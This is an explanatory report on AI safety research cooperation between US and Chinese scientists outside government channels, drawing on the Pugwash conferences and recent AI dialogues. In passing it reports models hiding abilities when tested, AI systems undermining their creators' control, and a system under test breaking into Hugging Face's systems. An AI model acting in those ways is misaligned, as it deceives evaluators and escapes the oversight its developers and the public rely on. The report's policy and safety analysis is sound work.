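# Cooperation on AI safety research across rival states without their governments: feasibility and precedents

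## What it means for scientists to cooperate around their governments

Cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) safety research across rival states is joint work by scientists, universities, companies and private foundations in those states to make AI systems behave as their builders intend and to test whether the systems do so. Governments sponsor some of this work. It is unclear how much of it researchers can do without their governments' money, approval or participation, and whether the work they do that way has any effect.

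Suppose that a laboratory in Beijing and another in California want to test the same AI model for dangerous behaviour. They might check, for instance, whether it would help an amateur make a pathogen and whether it hides its abilities when it detects a test. Castro (2025) made a very similar proposal in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. He suggested joint "red-team" exercises, in which researchers deliberately probe advanced models for ways to misuse them, under academic or multilateral frameworks that protect each side's intellectual property. His employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington, stressed in its summary, *China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (ITIF, 2025), that the two countries need no shared laws to do this.

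### What the two laboratories would be testing

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Its developer starts with a network of numerical parameters, called weights, and uses large amounts of data and computing power (compute) to adjust them until the model can write, reason and program. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a Beijing-based group, defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for size or training compute, so an unchanged model can drop out of the category within months. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, while others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

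Technical AI safety research is the scientific and engineering part of making such models safe. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, include work in computer science, engineering, mathematics and similar fields, but exclude activities such as sharing information about regulation. Some of this research changes how a model behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers that earn higher ratings. Other researchers study a model's internal workings to learn how it arrives at an answer. The two laboratories would be doing evaluation, which is structured testing of what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluation is difficult because a model may detect the test and perform below its abilities. *The 2026 Singapore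 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes among its priorities tests that still work under those conditions.

### Five dependencies

To run their test the laboratories depend on others for permission, money, people, materials and use.

*Permission* means visas for travel and licences for anything the law counts as an export. American law defines exports broadly. If a US laboratory releases controlled technology to a foreign national, that is a "deemed export" even if the person never leaves the country. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government directed the American developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees, from two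 of its models. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. A joint test that relied on either model would have stopped that day for both the American and the Chinese scientists.

*Money* for salaries, travel and computing time need not come from a state. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and security since 2019 with private funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, describes the arrangement in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in an essay contest.

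Cooperation requires researchers whose employers will let them take part and whose colleagues abroad will believe them. According to Li's essay, Chinese bodies that work on AI governance are closer to the state than Western ones, and a Western researcher often cannot tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or an official one.

*Materials* are the model, the compute and the data. The two laboratories can use an open-weight model without asking a company for anything, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* estimates that such models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. To use a closed model, they need the developer's consent, and the developer may need its government's. Compute is scarcer on the Chinese side because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips. That dispute was still unresolved when the two presidents met in November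 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Data can also be a problem because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, tests for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers draw on information that bears on national security.

Finally, somebody has to *use* the result. A developer might delay a release, or a regulator might write a rule. It is not obvious who should receive the two laboratories' findings. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models or deciding on their release, and that no Chinese body has clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

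Bypassing a government is therefore a matter of degree, and a project can be independent in some of these respects but not others. If the laboratories take a foundation's grant, download an open-weight model and each run the test at home, they need very little from either state until they have a result and need someone to use it. Singapore's government, rather than Washington or Beijing, convened the conference behind the Singapore agenda, and the contributors came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei as well as from state bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Individuals also differ in how close they are to their governments. *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* describes unofficial talks whose participants include people with no part in official life, private citizens very close to their governments, and officials who attend "in their private capacity".

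Scientists can depend on a government without being controlled by it, as when a ministry pays for a laboratory and leaves its scientists alone. Insulation is how little power a government or funder has to decide who takes part, what the researchers study and what they publish. Private money alone is weak evidence of insulation, because a private donor can pay for a meeting and choose every guest.

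### Talks, parallel work and joint work

Diplomats sort conversations between rivals into "tracks" according to who takes part. Track 1 means talks between officials, such as the Shenzhen meeting of November 2026. After that meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Track 1.5 mixes officials with private experts. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, a primer from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives the example of a dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran until 2019 and included serving American and Chinese officials, retired officials and think-tank experts. Track 2 means talks between private experts only, such as the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The American diplomat Joseph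 Montville coined the term "Track Two" in 1981.

The tracks describe talks, but the Beijing and California laboratories want to run an experiment, so it helps to distinguish coordination from collaboration. Bucknall and colleagues use *coordination* when parties agree on goals and pursue them separately, *collaboration* when they do the work jointly, and *cooperation* for both, though they concede that scholars have not settled on these terms. They class the Seoul Ministerial Statement as coordination because ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed shared aims for AI in it but undertook no joint work. Their example of collaboration is a joint test by the American and British AI safety institutes, the state-backed bodies that test advanced AI in each country. In their agreement, quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the two institutes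 planned at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model and considered exchanging staff.

The two laboratories could coordinate by agreeing on a test procedure that each runs at home, or collaborate by pooling staff, machines and raw results, which would require much more permission.

### Why the United States and China are the main case

The United States and China build the world's most advanced AI systems, and each regards AI as critical to a contest for supremacy, according to Sheehan (2026) in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. An arrangement between any other pair of rivals would leave out most frontier models.

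Their scientists also already work together. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety specifically, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans and remained so through 2022, the last complete year of data. Such collaboration is still limited, since Americans write a large majority of their safety papers with no foreign co-author. But researchers in the two countries were working together before the present rivalry over AI. Microsoft set up a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the methods behind current AI. The two governments took up the subject later, and AI first reached the agenda of a meeting between their presidents in 2023.

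### The case for going around governments

Advocates of unofficial cooperation argue that official talks are unreliable. Li's essay contrasts AI with climate policy, where American and Chinese cooperation depended on support from national leaders and shrank when President Trump withdrew his in his first term. Li argues that research on AI governance needs no diplomatic agreement or state budget, so a hostile government has less to withdraw. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) makes the broader point that unofficial meetings can keep a channel open when officials are not speaking to each other.

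Li thought that an official framework for AI might not emerge under the present administration, but within months the two presidents had agreed to a governmental dialogue. Bessent now expects it to include an exchange of practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the same November summit, however, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi urged coordination on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Official talks are no longer stalled, but it is still fair to say that they depend heavily on two presidents, and the case for private channels requires only that.

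Another argument is that the risks cross borders regardless of what politicians do. Once a developer releases a model's weights, they spread internationally and nobody can recall them. A 2026 commentary from Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS, cites an incident in which an OpenAI system under test reportedly got into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and the responders contained it with help from an open model by the Chinese company Z.ai. The author takes this as a reason for sustained communication. The incident also shows that useful help can cross the border without such communication, because an open-weight model is available to whoever needs it.

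In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues cite this case along with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory, and the International Space Station. These were all dealings between states, so they are good evidence that rivals can cooperate on sensitive technology but rather poor evidence that scientists can do so by themselves. The better argument that scientists can is that academics work with foreign colleagues because those colleagues know something useful, a motive that has little to do with geopolitics.

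Sheehan's rule of thumb for sharing is that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. He would use unofficial Track 2 talks for less sensitive subjects and leave the rest to governments.

### The case against

The oldest objection is that private citizens have no mandate. According to Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), George Shultz, US Secretary of State in the 1980s, wrote that he was often "somewhat leery" of Track 2. He worried that the participants, whose motives he did not doubt, would get in the way of official diplomacy and confuse others about the US position. This objection is strongest when private experts discuss what their governments might concede. It is much weaker against laboratory tests, because measuring what a model can do commits no government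 to anything.

Leakage to a rival is a more serious objection for technical work. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, argues that safety techniques are frequently dual use. A test of how well a model can help with a cyberattack could also be used to train a model to help more effectively. Research into models' internal workings has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to developers short of chips. Even work that only improves safety might backfire, because a state that trusts its AI more may put it to riskier uses. American officials declined to give Pakistan permissive action links because they similarly feared that better control over launch would encourage it to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness.

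RAND argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up, though it grants some truth to the reply that capable Chinese researchers will discover most of the same things anyway. This is less of a concern if the two laboratories exchange only results from an open-weight model they both already have, which reveal little, than if they exchange the test itself, which may reveal a lot. RAND prefers exchanges on non-technical subjects such as incident reporting. It does not recommend avoiding contact altogether, because in its reading of the nuclear case, earlier contact between experts helped the Americans and Soviets cooperate, and the lack of it hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan.

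The last objection is that unofficial groups cannot make anyone do anything, because a private agreement between scientists has no inspectors or penalties. Sheehan expects the most consequential decisions on AI safety to be made inside each country, based on national and political self-interest. Even people who fund such work have doubts about how it is supposed to succeed. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a guide for donors, calls public accounts of its value "often extremely fuzzy", because they invoke trust and common ground without explaining how either changes what a state does.

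The usual remedy is to build a link to government. USIP says unofficial dialogues succeed most when they have some connection to formal policy, and recommends that participants brief officials on what they have learned. The two laboratories would therefore tell an agency in each government about the test, perhaps before running it. The agencies would then be more likely to act on the result, but they could also object to the choice of model, the participants or the plan to publish.

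## Private meetings of scientists: the Pugwash conferences

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are the best-known attempt to keep scientists' talks private and still reach governments. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957 to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons, and the organisation still exists. In 1995 it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the Polish-born British physicist who was its secretary general from 1959 to 1973.

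In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels treats Pugwash as a precedent for the recent dialogues between Chinese and Western AI scientists. He credits it with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. He gives no evidence for these claims, and historians have found better evidence for some than for others.

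### How it began

The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and by early 1955 scientists in several countries were alarmed by the weapon's power and the fallout from tests. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell circulated a draft warning, which Albert Einstein signed shortly before his death. Russell read the warning to reporters in London on 9 July 1955. It had 11 signatories, according to Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955). *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) called on scientists to meet and assess the danger, and its signatories said they spoke "not as members of this or that nation, continent or creed".

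Russell was a firm anti-communist, but his co-signatories included the French communist physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Leopold Infeld of the Polish Academy of Sciences. No Soviet scientist signed. Russell had sent a draft to the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who replied that he was cautiously in favour but wanted to revise the text face to face, which never happened. The Presidium of the Communist Party's Central Committee, the country's ruling body, had approved Skobeltsyn's reply, according to Fabian Lüscher's study of Soviet records in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, edited by Kraft and Sachse (2020).

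McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* attributes the two-year wait for the conference to organisational and political difficulties. The organisers planned to meet in India in January 1957 but abandoned the plan after the Suez crisis. In October 1956 Russell met Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, in the Welsh village of Chirk. According to Topchiev's notes, Russell promised that participants would meet as scientists, pass resolutions only unanimously and keep disputed political questions off the agenda. Russell then asked what he thought of the revolution that had broken out in Hungary two days earlier. Topchiev answered that he could hardly judge, since he had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other.

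Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, paid for the first meeting, in July 1957, and hosted it at his estate in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries attended. The Soviet group was Topchiev, Skobeltsyn, the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin and Vladimir Pavlichenko, who was officially Topchiev's translator but also monitored the meeting for the KGB.

Eaton's money came from no government, but accepting it created political problems of its own. He befriended the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, called publicly for cooperation with the Soviet Union and received the International Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. The American participants decided that being associated with him was too damaging at home, and they began refusing his support. They were short of money for years afterwards, because other donors were wary of Pugwash too. Sachse attributes the break with Eaton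 to considerations specific to the United States, which shows how far domestic politics could shape an international body. Zaidi, in *The Pugwash scientists’ conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, describes a contest between Eaton and the scientists for influence over the early conferences, and argues that historians have been too quick to dismiss Eaton as naive.

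### How a conference worked

A Continuing Committee, formed in December 1957, ran the organisation. Its five members were Russell, Rotblat, Skobeltsyn, the British physicist Cecil Powell and Eugene Rabinowitch, a Russian-born American biophysicist. They chose the place and programme of each conference and invited the guests, usually on the recommendation of someone who had already attended. Nobody could apply to join. A "Pugwashite" was a person who had been to a conference, and one invitation did not guarantee another. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least once.

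Participants came as private individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves", as Rotblat put it. They wrote papers for the organisers to circulate in advance, then spent three to five days in a good hotel discussing them. The sessions ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. A scientist could therefore suggest a concession without anyone holding him to it later. The committee also set aside small rooms for unplanned conversations and arranged picnics, concerts and museum visits. From 1961 the programme regularly included working groups, and study groups followed later in the decade to examine arms-control problems in more detail.

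Participants could also issue a statement. The third conference met in Kitzbühel and Vienna in September 1958 and produced the Vienna Declaration, six pages on the arms race, the hazards of bomb tests and the responsibilities of scientists. The organisers had it read out to an audience of 10,000. Topchiev told his Academy that the delegates had fought over the wording and that the Soviet view had prevailed.

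As a last step, participants with access to officials at home told them what they had learned. Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attended the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Canada in spring 1958, and then reported to President Eisenhower and to the President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists in the White House. Soviet delegates wrote reports for the Academy, and some of these reached the Central Committee.

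The founders believed, or at least often said, that scientists share a common language and can put national loyalties aside in discussion. Kraft and Sachse call these claims useful myths. Delegates argued along national lines at almost every meeting, especially during crises, but the idea of a scientific community gave them a reason to come and perhaps to come back.

### The test ban

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Participants had discussed some aspect of a test ban at nine of the first eleven Pugwash conferences. Much of the discussion was about inspection, because neither side would trust a ban without some way to detect cheating, and physicists could help with that.

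The American record is mixed. After Lac Beauport, Wiesner told the advisory committee that a test ban would not endanger national security, because Soviet testing could not reduce the value of American weapons. In March 1960, Rabinowitch tried to interest George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, in the conferences, but Kistiakowsky answered that he was "not at all sure" of their value.

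That changed with John F. Kennedy's election. Wiesner attended the Pugwash conference in Moscow in late November 1960 and afterwards told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a nuclear test ban. He then became Kennedy's science adviser. In a 1987 letter, he recalled that his Soviet contacts had been "very important to me in my effort to achieve a nuclear test-ban". In the Kraft and Sachse volume, the historian Paul Rubinson considers the period around the treaty the high point of Pugwash's political influence in the United States.

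Wiesner was recalling events from more than two decades earlier, and had a personal stake in the story. Still, nobody disputes that he held the post or that he knew the Soviet scientists, and a president's adviser is better placed to advise if he has talked at length with the other side.

It is much harder to find a Soviet change of mind that the conferences could have caused. The Party already wanted a test ban, on its own terms, and sent its scientists to Pugwash to argue for one. In 1959 it told them to demand an immediate and permanent end to all tests and to dismiss American and British worries about whether inspectors could detect underground and high-altitude explosions. Khrushchev tested when he wished. He abandoned a unilateral halt ten days after the press conference on the Vienna Declaration, and the Soviet Union resumed testing again just before delegates met in Vermont in September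 1961.

Others may deserve credit for the treaty. Kennedy's science advisers favoured arms control whether or not they had been to Pugwash. Pugwash was also not the only private channel, since Norman Cousins, an American journalist, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 to August 1963. The treaty also left underground tests legal. These were the hardest to verify, so the negotiators avoided the problem on which the physicists had most to offer. Pugwash probably gave one influential American better information than he would otherwise have had, but that is not enough to credit it with bringing about the treaty.

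### Missile defence

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. The reasoning was that a country able to shoot down a small number of missiles might be tempted to strike first, destroy most of the enemy's force on the ground and rely on its defences to stop whatever came back. The enemy, foreseeing this, would build more missiles. Supporters of Pugwash claim that American scientists persuaded their Soviet colleagues of this argument, and that the Soviet scientists persuaded their leaders.

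There is good evidence that Pugwash created the setting in which this could have happened. At Lac Beauport the Hungarian-born American physicist Leo Szilard suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists should meet separately to discuss disarmament. Topchiev took the idea home and put it to Khrushchev in June 1958, with the support of Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme. The Presidium approved it on 17 June. The meeting did not take place until after the Moscow conference of 1960, but it grew into a lasting forum, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group. This account is documented at more of its steps than any other claim made for the conferences.

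The evidence that the forum changed Soviet minds about missile defence is weaker. The argument against defences depends on accepting that peace may rest on each side's ability to destroy the other, and in 1959 the Soviet leadership rejected that idea. Szilard sent Khrushchev a paper that defended the idea. Topchiev passed the paper to the Central Committee with a note complaining of its "cynical price list of cities" that each side might destroy. He advised against printing it in the Soviet Union, because the editors would have to attack it and so spoil relations with a useful contact.

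Soviet experts must therefore have changed their views considerably if they accepted the argument by 1972, and the study group gave Americans an opportunity to persuade them. Bernd Kubbig, a German political scientist who studied the treaty's history in 1996, called the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers", which credits them only with opening the way for others. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista (1999) gives separate chapters to missile defence under Khrushchev and under his successor Leonid Brezhnev. There are also possible explanations other than persuasion. A Soviet planner who thought that the defences would not work, or would cost too much, had reason to accept a limit whatever an American physicist told him.

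### A line that stayed open

Another claim is that Pugwash let the two sides keep talking when official relations broke down. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory. Topchiev wrote to Rabinowitch on 24 May to protest, copying in the rest of the committee, and urged them to speak out publicly against American policy. Rabinowitch replied within two weeks, regretting the setback to relations and insisting that the network was most valuable in just such a crisis. The Moscow conference went ahead that November, and Rotblat attributed its earlier postponements mainly to the American election campaign.

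The scientists stayed in touch, but the correspondence also shows one side using the channel to recruit the other for a propaganda campaign, so contact did not guarantee useful discussion. Western governments nonetheless began to see a use for the conferences in the early 1960s. People close to those governments started to attend, including Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and government consultant, and the British scientist Solly Zuckerman.

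Some of the other claims come from insiders. For example, Martin Kaplan, who had been secretary general of Pugwash, argued that it helped the movement to prohibit chemical and biological weapons. He may well be right, since participants often know things that nobody wrote down.

### What historians conclude

Evangelista is the leading defender of the view that the meetings mattered. In *Unarmed Forces*, he used Russian archives and interviews to argue that scientists and physicians who worked across the Cold War divide made an important contribution to arms control. He was responding to the belief that their influence was negligible and that President Reagan deserved sole credit for ending the Cold War. Abrams (2001), reviewing the book, dismisses the story of Reagan's decisive "hard line" as conservative mythology. But even if Reagan deserves much less credit than his admirers give him,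 it does not follow that Pugwash deserves more.

Later historians who worked from archives are more cautious. Kraft and Sachse call influence a "thorny question" and distinguish direct effects on a policy from indirect effects on the climate of opinion in which officials make it. Both are hard to prove, though they think indirect effects are more likely. They prefer to ask what the conferences meant to the people involved, and they suggest that Pugwash's long life is a sign that it was useful. Its long life is weaker evidence than it looks, since an organisation can last because its members enjoy it or governments find it convenient, without changing any decision.

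Pugwash's influence is hard to trace partly because its own rules limited the written record. The leaders preferred to settle sensitive matters by telephone or in person and were wary of writing them down. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists the private nature of the conferences among the main obstacles to research. Confidentiality encouraged people to speak freely, but because of it nobody can now connect most of what they said to a government's decision.

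The surviving documents need careful reading. Soviet delegates had to convince the Party that their trips were worthwhile, so they stressed how loyally they had defended its policies. The public statement after the Moscow conference called the discussions "cordial and constructive", but the Soviet delegation reported internally that it had faced American accusations from the start. Each version suited its audience, and perhaps neither describes the atmosphere accurately.

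### How independent it was

Pugwash had little insulation from government on the Soviet side. The Communist Party approved the delegates, briefed them before they left and expected a report when they returned. Chinese and Czechoslovak participants worked under similar control.

The Party also told the delegates what to argue. In 12 pages of directives for Lac Beauport, it instructed them to campaign for a ban on nuclear weapons and to point to Sputnik, launched the previous October, as a sign of what Soviet rockets could do. It also instructed them to maintain that civil nuclear installations posed no danger, although research on the effects of low doses of radiation had barely begun in the Soviet Union. A government had thus decided in advance what its scientists would say on a factual question within their expertise.

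The Party used the results at home. In summer 1957 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko proposed exploiting the growing movement of scientists against nuclear tests. By 13 August the authorities had collected signatures from 198 scientists for a statement that praised Pugwash and supported the latest Soviet proposal, a test halt with no inspections. In early September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in Moscow for a conference that the Central Committee had ordered about a month earlier.

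Western scientists could form their own opinions, but they still faced pressure from their governments. In 1958 the French scientist Michel Magat missed a radiation conference in Vermont because American officials delayed his visa. He suspected that they objected to his pacifism, and he warned Rabinowitch that Pugwash might lose guests the same way if it met in the United States. At the start of the 1960s Senator Thomas Dodd called the conferences "communist conclaves" and the American participants dupes in a report. Other critics claimed that the Central Intelligence Agency controlled the American group, which Rubinson considers false.

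Many scientists also stayed away from Pugwash. When Rotblat sent out a questionnaire, only 20 percent of scientists in Western countries replied. He then surveyed British scientists to find out why, and reported that 48 percent favoured Pugwash, 27 percent opposed it and 25 percent did not care. 17.5 percent said they had not replied earlier because they wanted no part in anything political.

Defenders of Pugwash reply that the ties to government that made a delegate less independent also made him useful. The argument came up at Kitzbühel in 1958, when Topchiev opened with a telegram of welcome from Khrushchev and some Western scientists took it as proof that the Soviet delegates merely repeated their government's position. Topchiev answered that the telegram showed how much influence Soviet scientists had on the government. This was self-flattering but had some truth to it. Rotblat and Rabinowitch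 were outsiders in London and Washington and had to rely on better-connected colleagues such as Wiesner, while Topchiev could write to Khrushchev directly. Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength": under a centralised regime, scientists have less freedom to criticise but, if the regime trusts them, easier access to its leaders. A Soviet physicist with no official standing could not have put Szilard's proposal for bilateral talks before the Presidium.

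A delegate's closeness to power is an advantage if his task is to carry a proposal to a leader and bring back an answer, and the other side loses little if it knows that he speaks under instruction. The same closeness is a serious handicap when the task is to find out whether something is dangerous, as the directive on nuclear installations shows. It also restricts the subjects that a meeting can take up. Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet physicist and dissident, wrote to Pugwash asking it to judge both superpowers by the same standard and to defend persecuted scientists, but Pugwash depended on Moscow's goodwill and was badly placed to do either.

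Scientists can also lose their access to government. When Lyndon Johnson succeeded Kennedy, he cut the connections between the American Pugwash scientists and his government. According to Rubinson, the accusations of communist sympathy encouraged him to do this, and he had little liking for scientists in general. The Americans could still meet their Soviet colleagues, but they found it increasingly hard to learn about or influence their own country's nuclear policy.

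## Meetings of Chinese and Western AI scientists since 2019

Since 2019, Chinese and Western experts have met privately to discuss the dangers of AI. Their meetings resemble the Pugwash conferences but have left a better public record, in the form of signed statements, glossaries and research agendas. This makes it easier to see what the participants asked for and whether anyone did it.

The two main series are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together mostly computer scientists, and the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, which is for specialists in technology and national security. Other series overlap with these. A broader US–China dialogue on the digital economy reached its eighth round in October 2025 (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement*, 2025). Tsinghua's Center for International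 Security and Strategy (CISS), the Chinese partner in the Brookings talks, also held four rounds with European experts in 2024 and 2025 (Tsinghua CISS, *Summary and Key Outcomes*, 2026) and a fifth in February 2026. By June 2026 these four series had held at least 32 meetings, eight of which also covered subjects other than AI.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The Safe AI Forum, a small organisation founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, runs the series with local partners, which have included the Berggruen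 Institute in Venice, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and an AI governance group at Oxford University for the London meeting.

IDAIS says the forum accepts no money from corporate AI laboratories, which removes one conflict of interest but does not show who funds it. In an essay for China Focus, Li attributes most of the funding for unofficial work of this kind to private philanthropy, naming Berggruen, Minderoo and Open Philanthropy. People from AI companies still take part. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, signed the Beijing statement, and a researcher at Anthropic signed the Venice one.

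The participants write a statement at each meeting. In Beijing in March 2024, they compared research agendas and possible regulations on the first day and had agreed on a text by the end of it. The next day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads. IDAIS reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". In Venice that September, the scientists again based the text on the first day's discussions, and on the second day they took it to a group of policymakers and other experts that included Mary Robinson, the former President of Ireland. In London they drafted and signed the statement over three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). People sign under their own names, so their signatures don't commit their employers or governments.

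Some signatories were not scientists, and at least one was a government official. Those who signed in Venice included an assistant chief executive of the Singapore government agency that regulates media and communications, four members of the Safe AI Forum's staff, and the president of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the meeting.

### From red lines to terrorists

The signatories of the first statement met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In very general terms, they called for coordinated action on safety research and governance to prevent uncontrolled development from posing "unacceptable risks to humanity".

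In Beijing the scientists were more specific. They proposed "red lines", under which nobody should develop AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators, or that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

Six months later, in Venice, the scientists discussed the institutions that such limits would need. They described AI safety as a "global public good" and asked states to treat it as a separate area in which academics and engineers could cooperate. They proposed international agreements for AI emergencies, a framework requiring developers to give assurances of safety, and more money for research into verification. Like a nuclear test ban, the red lines would need verification so that each country could check that the others were complying.

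The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 was about deception. The participants, who included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They wanted governments to require safety tests before release and monitoring before and after it. They called again for red lines, this time verifiable ones, and for an international body to coordinate standards. They also asked for research into systems that are safe by design, instead of relying on safeguards that developers add later.

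The London statement of April 2026 is mainly about what other people might do with AI. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published it in both languages in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expected that within a year terrorists, criminals and lone individuals with minimal capacity would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that had previously required a state. They thought some damage was already likely.

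To reduce the risk of cyberattacks, they recommended that governments and developers agree on capability levels at which a developer must test a model and delay its release. They wanted a legal compact to set these levels because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. Developers would also give early model access to vetted defenders, who could repair weaknesses before attackers found them. To reduce the risk of biological misuse, they recommended that developers of open-weight models remove the most dangerous material from the training data, and that governments require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. They mentioned loss of control over AI, which had dominated the Shanghai meeting, only as one of the future risks.

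The change of subject partly reflects the technology, since AI had become much better at hacking. It also makes agreement easier, because a red line restricts what American and Chinese companies may build, whereas a terrorist with a capable model threatens both governments and neither has to accept blame for him. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings talks, lists misuse by such groups among the two countries' shared worries. Many of the London proposals also need no treaty. For example, the United States and China could each expand its own capacity to test models without waiting for the other.

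The English and Chinese versions of the London statement differ slightly. In English, the signatories ask states to "commit to prevention efforts", but in Chinese they ask states to commit to working *together* on prevention, which is a larger request. They describe the stakes as "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in English and as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese, probably because of a translator's error. The difference over working together could matter if a government ever used the text as a basis for negotiation.

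### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and its glossary

The Brookings–Tsinghua talks began in October 2019, four years before IDAIS. The two teams meet in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). Li's essay gives 12, which was correct in February 2025. About 30 to 40 people attend, including Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and other former officials.

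The discussions have become more practical. In Dubai in November 2025, the participants worked through two scenarios, one about national security threats from non-state actors and one about AI systems that behave inconsistently. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) also mentions a framework for sorting AI risks by severity. In Munich three months later, the teams again discussed misuse by non-state actors, along with nuclear and biological security, according to *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI and International Security"* (Tsinghua CISS, 2026). The Chinese researchers then published a collection of essays on misuse by non-state actors, Lu, Xiao and colleagues' *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026). Both main series took up this topic within the same few months.

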